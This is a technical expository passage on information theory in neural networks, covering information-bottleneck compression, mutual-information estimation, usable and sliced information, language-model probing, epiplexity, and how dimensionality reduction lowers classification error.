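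In wide layers, even very coarse bins can fail to show any change. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each unit of their MNIST network just two bins, one for negative and one for positive activations. At all layers throughout training, the binned information stayed close to 13.3 bits, the amount needed to identify one of 10,000 images. A layer of 128 units with two bins each has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so almost every image gets its own. Yet the features were clustering. In the last two layers, images of the same digit moved closer together than images of different digits, and the binned information of most individual units in the third layer fell.

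Adding noise solves the problem of infinite values but makes entropy hard to estimate. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues prove in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) that the number of samples needed to estimate a noisy layer's entropy grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. For the small tanh network, 4 billion samples were needed in theory to guarantee an error of about 1.2 bits. The researchers used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the estimate.

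Large values of mutual information are hard to confirm from samples, even without noise. Suppose one source has unlimited entropy, and a second source chooses uniformly from a list of a billion values drawn from the first. The second source has an entropy of log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits, but 10,000 samples from it contain no repeats about 95% of the time, so they look like samples from the first source. No method that works for every distribution can therefore reliably certify an entropy above about 30 bits from 10,000 samples. Doubling the number of samples raises this limit by only 2 bits, because the list can then be four times as long. The same limit applies to mutual information, since I(X;T) equals H(X) when T is a copy of X.

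Methods that make assumptions about the distribution can give larger values, but the accuracy of those values depends on the assumptions. Gabrié and colleagues compared their formula with two common estimators that infer entropy from the distances between samples. They used random two-layer networks with 1,000 units per layer, where the formula is exact in the limit of large layers. Both estimators overestimated the entropy in linear and hardtanh networks. In ReLU networks, their estimates grew with the size of the weights as fast as in a linear network, when they should have grown half as fast.

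The data processing inequality provides a check on such estimates. If the chain X → T₁ → T₂ holds and the estimated information about the input is higher for T₂ than for T₁, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Using this check requires first confirming that the chain holds for the quantities being measured.

Suppose a layer outputs a normally distributed signal with variance 1, and the next layer multiplies it by 10. To make the mutual information finite, a researcher adds noise of variance 1 to whichever layer is being measured. The first layer then has ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information about the signal, and the second has ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.33 bits. Both values are correct, but the second assumes a noiseless first layer, so the two noisy quantities do not form a Markov chain and the inequality does not apply to them. If the network itself adds the noise at both layers, the multiplication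 amplifies the first layer's noise along with the signal, and the second layer has ½ log₂ (1 + 100/101) ≈ 0.496 bits. This is slightly less than the first layer has, consistent with the inequality.

Gabrié and colleagues, and Saxe and colleagues in their linear networks, assumed noise only when calculating information, so the inequality does not constrain how their values compare across layers. In Goldfeld and colleagues' networks, the noise is part of the network, so an increase in information about the input from one layer to the next would be an estimation error. Assumed noise also makes networks harder to compare. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so do equally well on new data, but have different amounts of information about the input under the same assumed noise.

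### A generalized bottleneck

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) propose repairing the theory by replacing I(X;T) with another measure of complexity. They start from synergy, the information that several features give together but not separately. For example, two independent fair bits together determine their exclusive or, but neither bit alone gives any information about it. Westphal and colleagues argue that functions with more synergy do better on new data, so training should favour them.

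For an input with N features, their complexity term is

(1/2N) Σ [ I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) + I(Xⁱ;Q) ],

where Xⁱ is one feature of the input, X⁻ⁱ is all the others, and the sum runs over the features. Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the correct labels, which gives extra weight to outputs that go with a label more often than chance would produce. The term is small when the prediction depends on all the features jointly.

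With this term in place of I(X;T), Westphal and colleagues found compression in networks with five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed it only for tanh. The new term also fell during training in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. They prove that if training accuracy is perfect, the new objective is at least as large as the original one. The proof uses the data processing inequality to show that the output has no more information about the input than a hidden layer does.

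However, the new term does not measure how much the features keep about the input. Suppose a network predicts perfectly, so that Q is the same as Y, and the input is two independent fair bits. If the target is the first bit, the term is ¼ × (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.5 bits. If the target is the exclusive or of the two bits, the term is 0. Yet in both cases the output has 1 bit of information about the input. When accuracy is perfect, the term depends only on the data, so two networks get the same value however much their hidden layers keep or discard. A fall in this term therefore doesn't confirm the original claim about hidden layers. In their main experiments, Westphal and colleagues also estimate their terms by binning, as before, and for the image classifiers they first reduce each image to 50 numbers.

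### Two phases in a language model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied the original question in large language models, including OLMo2 7B, whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They report a fitting phase followed by a long compression phase, and describe training as lossy compression, the kind MP3 files use to leave out sounds people cannot hear.

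Ordinary binning needs too much memory for models of this size, so they used a softer version:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction.
2. Pick 100 random reference directions.
3. Turn the vector's similarity to each reference direction into a probability, so that the closest directions get the highest probabilities and the total is 1.
4. Average these probabilities over all the vectors in a layer and compute the entropy of the result.
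5. Do the same for the vectors that belong to each value of X, and subtract the average of those entropies from the first.

The result is the mutual information between X and a reference direction drawn at random with these probabilities. Conklin and colleagues average it over the layers and divide by its maximum, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

Ideally X would be the whole text up to a given position, but long texts rarely repeat, so their probabilities can't be estimated. Conklin and colleagues let X be the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and let Y be the same number of tokens that follow. They measured both on 10,000 samples of web text.

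With single tokens, the model's information about X and Y first rose. Its information about X then fell slowly for most of training, while its information about Y held steady. This second phase began at about the time the model's prediction loss started to flatten, which is consistent with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account. With three or four tokens, the information about X and Y fell together in the second phase. The pattern persisted with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other collections of text.

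Not every model followed this two-phase pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 did, but the 1-billion version fluctuated after the first phase and made little progress towards compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress such varied data. In Pythia, another family of models, however, a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases, while a larger one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, which may have left the larger model undertrained.

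### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues also conclude that language models approach optimal compression, which they judge by how close the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) is to 1. Across 47 models, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for I(T;Y) alone.

They acknowledge that the line comes from the data processing inequality and is generally looser than the true bottleneck frontier, which is impractical to compute for a full vocabulary. As a result, features that are equally optimal can have different ratios. In the three-bit example, the best possible features with 0.25 bits about the input have a ratio of about 0.63, while the best with 1 bit have a ratio of 0.53, so the features that hold less about the input score higher. Some of the differences between language models could arise in the same way. Models with less information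 about the current token tended to have better benchmark scores, with a correlation of −0.38.

The inequality does not even guarantee that the ratio stays below 1 here, because the activation vector at a position depends on the whole preceding text, not only on X. Suppose a text begins with two independent fair bits, A and B, and the next token repeats A. A model that has learned this pattern can carry A forward to B's position. If X is only the current token, B, then I(X;T) = 0 but I(T;Y) = 1 bit. Some of the estimates with four tokens do put the ratio above 1. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, which is plausible, since most sequences of four tokens are rare. But with X defined this way, a ratio above 1 could also be real.

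### Coarse groups and exact equality

The theorem that a language model almost surely gives every prompt its own last-token state also covers training. The state's exact information about the prompt therefore stays at its maximum from the first step to the last, so a compression phase would not be a loss of this information.

The two results concern different quantities, as an example with two reference directions shows. Suppose a text contains only the tokens "cat" and "dog", equally often. At one point in training, the vector for "cat" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two directions, and the vector for "dog" has 0.1 and 0.9. The average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The probabilities for each token have an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the soft-binned information is the difference, 0.531 bits. Later in training, the vectors are closer together, with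 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "dog", and the soft-binned information falls to 0.029 bits. The two vectors still differ, so the exact vector always identifies the token, and the exact information is 1 bit at both points.

Soft binning cannot detect injectivity. With 100 reference directions, it can measure at most 6.64 bits per layer, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 can take up to 16.6 bits. It also ignores vector length, so it treats two vectors that point the same way as identical. In the models that Conklin and colleagues tested, the information about the current token ended at no more than 15% of the maximum, or about 1 bit per layer on average. When this measure falls, the vectors for different tokens have become more alike in their general direction, but an algorithm such as SIPIT, which compares exact states, could still recover the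 prompt.

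## Why can later features be more useful when they hold no more information?

In a standard image classifier, no layer holds more information about the label than the layer before it. But a simple model usually predicts the label better from a later layer's features than from an earlier layer's. Alain and Bengio (2016) measured this effect in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by training a separate linear probe for each layer and leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities.

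For ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error rates on validation images included:

| Features | Channels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number. Later blocks generally have more channels, so their probes received more inputs, which may explain part of the improvement. But the error rate still fell by 26 percentage points between blocks 8 and 13, which have the same number of channels.

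Layers can make features more useful even before training. In a small network for MNIST digits, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% while the network's weights were still random. The largest gain came at the first ReLU.

An intermediate layer can be more useful than the final one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a benchmark of text tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%.

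### Usable information

To describe such results, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader of mutual information with a limited one. They first choose a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f turns features t into a probability f(y|t) for every possible target y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

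H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1/f(y|t)).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without the features, when the reader must give the same probabilities every time. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which the loss may approach without reaching. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the features, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to the share of variance that linear regression explains.

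Processing can increase usable information only if it computes something that the predictors in the family cannot compute themselves. Suppose a feature map f turns X into T, and the family already contains every predictor that applies f and then predicts from the result. Any prediction the family can make from T can then also be made from X, so T is no more usable than X. A linear layer alone therefore never helps a linear probe, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. A ReLU can help, which fits the large gain Alain and Bengio saw at the first ReLU of their untrained network.

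### An example with two bits

Let A and B be independent fair bits and let the target Y be their exclusive or. The two bits determine Y, so they hold 1 bit of information about Y, but a linear classifier can use none of that information.

The classifier computes a score, s = w₁A + w₂B + c, and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its four possible scores satisfy

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1),

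because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The two scores on the left should be high, because Y is 1 there, and the two on the right should be low. Since the sums are equal, raising the scores on the left also raises those on the right. The loss is a convex function of the score, so the best compromise is to set all four scores to zero. Every prediction is then 50%, and the loss is 1 bit, the same as without the features. So I_V = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

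Now add the product AB as a third feature:

| A | B | AB | A + B − 2AB | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum of the three features, A + B − 2AB, now equals the target. With the score 10 × (A + B − 2AB − ½), the classifier's loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. Adding AB leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because AB is a function of A and B. A single ReLU unit can compute the product, since ReLU(A + B − 1) equals AB for all four inputs.

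Processing can also make information less usable without destroying it. Replacing (X₁, X₂) with (X₁ XOR X₂, X₂) in the three-bit example reduces the usable information for a linear classifier from 0.531 bits to 0.

### Encryption

Xu and colleagues also use RSA, a public-key encryption method, as an example. In a toy version, the public key is the pair (33, 3). To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the third power and takes the remainder after division by 33, so the message 2 becomes 8. The receiver raises the result to the seventh power and again takes the remainder, which turns 8 back into 2. Finding the exponent 7 requires the prime factors of 33, which are 3 and 11.

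Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and RSA's security rests on the assumption that factoring them would take far too long. The encrypted text still holds all of the original's information about any target, such as the topic of the message. But if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains only practical language-processing programs, the usable information is close to zero. Decryption increases the usable information without adding mutual information.

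Encryption also shows that usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction. A program can easily compute the encrypted text from the message and the public key, but it can't easily recover the message from the encrypted text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) relies on this asymmetry to describe what one representation makes available for predicting another.

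Restricting the reader also makes information easier to estimate from samples. For linear predictors, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and has no term for the number of dimensions. If inputs and targets are vectors of length at most 1, a million examples give an estimate within about 0.05 bits at least 90% of the time. The bound doesn't cover information that only a nonlinear predictor can use.

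### Fixed information, changing accuracy

The examples so far are artificial. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested whether usefulness can also vary independently of mutual information in trained networks. They studied a popular method that learns features without labels by training networks to maximise an estimate of mutual information.

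One experiment split each MNIST image into a top and a bottom half of 392 pixels each and trained an encoder for each half to maximise the estimated mutual information between the two encoders' outputs. A linear classifier was then trained to identify the digit from the top half's features. For comparison, a linear classifier on the top half's raw pixels was about 85% accurate.

In the first experiment, both encoders were invertible by design, so the true mutual information between their outputs equalled that between the two halves of the image, whatever the weights. Training on this exact value would not have changed the weights. Training used an estimate instead, and both the estimate and the accuracy of the linear classifier rose, with accuracy ending above the level for raw pixels.

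Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below that for raw pixels, although the encoder preserved all the information. They point out that a lossless image format such as PNG would probably have the same effect, because a linear classifier can do little with a compressed stream of bits.

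The improvement in the first experiment must therefore have come from how the method estimates mutual information. The estimators train a scoring function, called a critic, to tell matching pairs of halves from mismatched ones. In the estimator InfoNCE, the critic must find the right bottom half for each top half in a batch of 128, so the estimate can never exceed log₂ 128 = 7 bits. A simple critic can do this well only if the encoders give matching halves similar features and mismatched halves different ones. Tschannen and colleagues show that InfoNCE is closely related to older training methods that pull the features of matching pairs together and push those of other pairs apart. Mutual information does not measure the distances between features, because invertible maps can change those distances while leaving mutual information the same.

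Three further experiments supported this explanation:

- A more powerful critic can give a more accurate estimate of mutual information, but it led to worse features. With the most flexible of three critics, the features barely beat raw pixels, while the two simpler ones did clearly better.
- Convolutional encoders gave better features than fully connected ones when both reached the same estimated mutual information. When trained directly on the labels, the two types of network were about equally accurate, at 94%.
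- An encoder that started out almost perfectly invertible became steadily harder to invert as its features improved. The researchers had added noise to the images, and the encoder learned to shrink much of it.

So when a method trains by maximising mutual information, a high value is not enough to produce good features, and much of their quality depends on the architecture and the estimator. Earlier results from Deep InfoMax, another such method, had already suggested this. In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) found that its features improved significantly when the training objective accounted for which parts of an image are near each other.

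Tschannen and colleagues tested only half-images of digits, and only with linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might have found the invertible encoders' features equally useful. But the first two invertible-encoder experiments raised and lowered accuracy while the mutual information stayed the same, which shows that features can, in principle, become more or less useful without holding more or less information.

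### What does a probe measure?

The same distinction caused a dispute among researchers who use probes to study language models. A typical experiment trains a probe to predict a word's part of speech from a model's vector for that word. The dispute was over whether the probe's success shows that the model represents parts of speech or that the probe learned the task by itself.

Many researchers used simple probes to make the second possibility less likely. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label, and measuring how much better the probe does on the real task. A probe that does equally well on both may simply be memorising words.

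Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. If the purpose of a probe is to measure mutual information, its average loss gives a lower bound:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average loss of the probe.

Suppose the part of speech has an entropy of 3 bits. A linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the features hold at least 2.5 bits about it. If a larger probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, they hold at least 2.7 bits. The larger probe gives the better estimate, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the features containing the answer.

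But this view makes the experiment seem pointless. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, the language model they studied, never gives two different sentences the same features. The data processing inequality then implies that the features hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for BERT's features, the plain text, and the features of any other model that keeps sentences distinct.

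Pimentel and colleagues' measurements did not follow this pattern. They compared BERT's features with a control that represents each word without its context. Under their assumption, BERT's features determine the word, so they cannot hold less information than the control. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the probe must have used BERT's features less well than the control's. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimates were higher in every language, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

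Usable information is one such definition. It treats a simple probe as a deliberate limit on how information can be extracted, rather than as a poor way to measure mutual information. The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of V, and there may be no good reason to prefer linear probes to slightly more complex ones. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, and randomising the features are equivalent ways to control an experiment, and that either is better for choosing a probe than the probe's loss alone.

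Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the reader's data instead of its complexity. Their reader is a learner who starts with some prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

I_N(T→Y) = (average loss without T) − (average loss with T),

where both losses come from the learner's predictions after N examples, averaged over the true distribution. As N grows, this value approaches the true mutual information if the learner's hypotheses include the true distribution. Otherwise it approaches the usable information for the family of predictors that the learner considers. In a probing experiment, one can therefore look at how quickly the curve rises, not only at where it ends.

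Unlike mutual information, this measure can be negative. Suppose T and Y are independent fair bits, but a learner with no data assumes that they match with probability 2/3. Without T, the learner's average loss is 1 bit. With T, it rises to ½ log₂ (3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits, so the measure is −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell saw the same effect in English when they probed for grammatical relations. With few examples, features from BERT and two related models gave negative information because the probes overfitted. Simpler word vectors, which ignore context, gave positive information from the start. With more data, the contextual features gave more information than the word vectors, and ALBERT's gave the most. In the part-of-speech task, random word vectors slowly came closer to giving as much information as trained ones as the number of examples grew. The theory predicts this because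 both kinds of vector identify the word and so hold the same information.

### Sliced mutual information

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, define a measure that requires no family of predictors. They project each variable onto a random direction, which reduces it to a single number, compute the mutual information between the two numbers, and average over all directions. The average is zero only if the variables are independent, and it is much easier to estimate in high dimensions than ordinary mutual information.

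Processing can raise it, as one of their examples shows. Let X consist of two independent standard normal numbers, X₁ and X₂, and let Y = X₁. A random projection mixes the two numbers, so X₂ acts as noise. If a feature map multiplies X₂ by a factor a, the average over all directions works out as

log₂ (1 + 1/a) bits.

With a = 1, which leaves X unchanged, this value is 1 bit. Shrinking X₂ to a third of its size raises it to 2 bits, and shrinking X₂ to a tenth raises it to 3.46 bits. The ordinary mutual information is infinite in all three cases, because X₁ can be recovered exactly.

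Goldfeld and Greenewald also tried this on pairs of MNIST images that were either both zeros or both ones, so the two images shared at most 1 bit of information. A random linear map to ten features gave an estimated 0.075 bits of sliced information. A map trained to maximise this estimate gave 0.68 bits, and its weights resembled the digit 0. When the two images were independent, training raised the estimate to only 0.029 bits.

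*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows that sliced information does not measure how much a linear model could extract. Suppose X and Y each have 100 independent normal coordinates, and each coordinate of X has a correlation of 0.8 with the matching coordinate of Y. Their mutual information is about 74 bits, and linear regression can predict every coordinate of Y from its partner. But the sliced information is only about 0.005 bits, because two random directions seldom line up, and it stays below 0.05 bits even as the correlation approaches 1.

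Replacing every coordinate of X with a copy of its first coordinate, and doing the same for Y, destroys 99% of the mutual information, leaving 0.74 bits. The sliced information rises to the same 0.74 bits, because every projection now contains the one remaining number. Repetition can therefore increase sliced information, and Semenenko and colleagues found that training features to maximise it can make them collapse into redundant copies. A rise in sliced information could mean that a layer has made information more accessible, or that it has discarded most of it and repeated the rest.

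### Epiplexity

Usable information is defined relative to a target. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead define epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in a dataset as a whole.

The definition considers every program P that can assign a probability to the dataset D within a given time limit. One can describe the data by writing down the program and then using its probabilities to encode what the program leaves uncertain. Let |P| be the length of the program in bits, and let P* be the program that minimises the total

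|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(D)).

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P*|. Time-bounded entropy is the second term for that program, and it measures what still looks random. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to all strings. The pattern 010101… has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it contains regularities that take a long program to describe.

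Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their simpler method estimates epiplexity from the area under the loss curve, counting only the part above the final loss. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 tokens, and its losses on them, measured just before it trains on each one, are 8, 5, 4 and 3 bits per token. If the final loss is 3 bits per token, the excess losses are 5, 2, 1 and 0. These add up to 8, and multiplying by the 1,000 tokens in each batch gives an estimate of 8,000 bits. The area is zero for random data, where the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, where it falls almost at once. A long, steady decline gives a large area, which suggests that the network is storing more and more structure in its weights.

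This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long, trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The heuristic method typically gives values several times higher, but in Finzi and colleagues' tests, both methods ranked datasets in much the same way.

In one experiment, they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens. The results for three rules were:

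| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | High | Low | Does not fall |
| 54 | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

For all three rules, the first row determines the final one, so an ideal reader can predict it with certainty. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has moved 48 places. Under rule 30, the models learned no usable patterns. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn these regularities without simulating every step.

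Epiplexity depends on the learner's computing power, and more power can lower it. In another test with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let a model work through the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, this model suddenly did better than one that predicted the final row directly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. The model had probably learned the short rule itself and no longer needed the longer description in terms of shapes.

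Finzi and colleagues describe the results as information created by computation. They prove one case of this for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, because the seed determines it. But for an observer who cannot find the seed in a reasonable time, it has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, a standard assumption in modern cryptography. It shows an increase in apparent randomness, not structure, and the output's epiplexity stays close to constant. The evidence that computation can create structure comes from experiments such as the one with rule 54.

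High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure it measures will be useful for a given task, but it went along with better features in a test with chess games. Some models trained on games written in the usual order, with the final position at the end, and others on games with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the final position first were much better at judging which side was ahead. The total amount of information can be a poor guide to epiplexity. Among datasets of small images, web text and chess games, the images had the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

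### Does the inequality still hold?

The data processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and processing did not increase mutual information in any of these examples. Xu and colleagues write that usable information violates the inequality, and the papers on Bayesian and sliced information contain similar statements, but these quantities measure different things, such as how well a linear classifier can predict the target or how much a learner can get from 100 examples.

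The inequality even limits some of these measures. A linear probe can always match the overall frequencies of the classes by adjusting its constants, so H_V(Y) = H(Y). No predictor's average loss can be lower than H(Y|T). It follows that

I_V(T→Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

In the example with two bits, adding the product raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, and no further processing could raise it above 1. Similarly, the later layers of ResNet-50 bring a linear probe closer to a limit that the image sets. Sliced information has the same upper limit because projecting a variable onto a direction is a form of processing. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian information also has this limit, under a mild condition on the learner's beliefs.

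In an online essay replying to Xu and colleagues and to Pimentel and Cotterell, Nottingham makes another objection, that the processing function itself can add information. To show that processing can help a learner, Pimentel and Cotterell use a function that subtracts the true mean of a distribution from each data point. The learner does not know this mean, so whoever chose the function has supplied new information. Likewise, the function a trained network computes depends on its training data, which may be far larger than the data it later processes.

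This fairly describes the example with the mean and most trained networks. For a learner who is uncertain about the mean, the processed value depends on both the data point and the mean, so the Markov chain has to include both. But the objection does not explain every gain. The product AB helps a linear classifier although computing it requires no data, and Alain and Bengio's untrained layers, which had random weights, made digits easier to classify. Nottingham also argues that someone who breaks a code by trying every possibility needs to know the language of the message to recognise the right answer. This isn't necessary with RSA, because anyone can check a candidate message by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the ciphertext.

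## Why can processing data before classification reduce error?

Engineers often remove noise from an image, or encode it as a short vector, before training a classifier. Processing cannot lower the Bayes error, so it doesn't help an ideal classifier, but it can help one restricted to certain predictors, such as linear ones. Turgeman and Tirer ask whether it also helps a classifier that has the right form and lacks only labelled examples. They show that it does in a simple mathematical model, then test deep networks on noisy photographs.

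### The model

Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Inputs of one class scatter around a centre μ, and inputs of the other around −μ. The scatter is normally distributed and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The separation of the classes is

S = ‖μ‖² / σ².

An ideal classifier is given both centres and assigns each input to the nearer one. It makes a mistake when noise moves an input past the midpoint between them. This happens with probability Q(√S), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For S = 1, the Bayes error is therefore about 16%.

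A real classifier has to estimate the class centres. Turgeman and Tirer's classifier averages the N training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer. As N grows, it approaches the ideal classifier.

The processing step projects each input from d dimensions to k and always keeps the direction of μ. The distance between the centres and the noise in each remaining coordinate stay the same, so S does too. The discarded directions contain only noise unrelated to the class, so the projected input is sufficient for the class and the Bayes error stays at 16%.

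### Why fewer dimensions help

Each coordinate of an estimated centre has an average squared error of σ²/N, so the average for the whole estimate is σ²d/N. With σ = 1, d = 2,000 and N = 100, that is 20, while the squared distance between the true centres is only 4 when S = 1. Projecting to 1,000 dimensions lowers the squared error of each estimate to 10, and projecting to 100 dimensions lowers it to 1, while the true centres stay equally far apart.

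These errors matter because the classifier compares inputs along the line that joins its two estimated centres. In 2,000 dimensions, the squared length of that line is about 4 + 20 + 20 = 44. Only 4 of the 44 comes from the real difference between the classes, so the line points mostly in irrelevant directions.

Turgeman and Tirer derive a formula for the resulting error when both classes have N training examples:

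error ≈ Q( √S / √(1 + d/(2SN) + 1/N + d/(4SN²)) ).

The 1 under the root comes from the noise in the new input, and d/(2SN) comes from the tilt of the line. The other two terms are small corrections. For S = 1, d = 2,000 and N = 100, the sum is 1 + 10 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 11.06, and the error is Q(0.301), or about 38%. The same formula with k in place of d gives the error after the projection:

| Examples per class | Raw data, d = 2,000 | k = 1,000 | k = 100 |
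|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 38% | 34% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 16% | 16% |

The number of dimensions appears only in positive terms under the root, so reducing it lowers the error for every N. As N grows, every term except the 1 shrinks to zero, so both errors approach the Bayes error and the gain vanishes.

The formula is an approximation for large dimensions. Its inaccuracy is at most on the order of 1/√d for the raw data and 1/√k for the projected data. The theorem therefore proves only that the approximate error falls at every N, and for very large N the predicted gain is smaller than the bound on the formula's inaccuracy. In simulations with d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, averaged over 100 trials, the measured gains closely matched the formula.

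### Could a better classifier do without the projection?

A better way of learning from the same labelled examples would not make the projection unnecessary, at least in a nearly identical model where μ is equally likely to point in any direction. In *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, Lelarge and Miolane (2019) calculate the lowest error that any method can reach in that model from labelled examples alone, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. Their formula has the same form as Turgeman and Tirer's, but with only the two main terms, 1 + d/(2SN), under the root. It also gives 38% for the example above.

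The projection to 100 dimensions reduces the error to 21% because it supplies information about the direction of μ that the 200 labelled examples do not.

Reducing the number of dimensions without that knowledge increases the error. A random projection from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 would keep only about half of the squared distance between the centres, so S would fall from 1 to about 0.5. By the formula, the error would rise from 38% to 42%. Fan and Fan (2008) prove in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* that if the squared distance between the centres grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, a classifier that projects the data onto a single random direction does no better than guessing.

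Fan and Fan had also shown that, in many dimensions, estimation errors can make a classifier that uses every feature as bad as guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. They were interested in tumour classification, where researchers may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Their remedy is to test each feature separately for a difference between the classes and keep the most significant ones. This uses no extra data, but it assumes that the classes differ strongly in only a few features. That assumption is also knowledge about the distribution, and it does not hold in Lelarge and Miolane's model, where the classes are equally likely to differ in any direction.

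### Learning the projection without labels

Turgeman and Tirer show that unlabelled examples can be used to estimate the direction of μ. Because the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, the inputs have variance σ² + ‖μ‖² along μ and only σ² in every perpendicular direction. A standard algorithm can find the direction of greatest variance, and with enough unlabelled examples this direction comes arbitrarily close to that of μ. The classifier still needs some labelled examples to determine which end of the line belongs to which class.

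When Turgeman and Tirer learned the projection from 50,000 unlabelled examples, the gains followed the same trends as in the theory. With 5 million examples, the gains were closer to the predicted values.

The construction is somewhat artificial because it keeps k − 1 directions that contain only noise along with the direction of μ. Anyone who knew μ's direction would do better to keep only that direction, which would reduce the error with 100 examples per class to about 16%, almost the Bayes error. The projection to 1,000 dimensions is better understood as a model of real preprocessing, which removes only some of the irrelevant variation.

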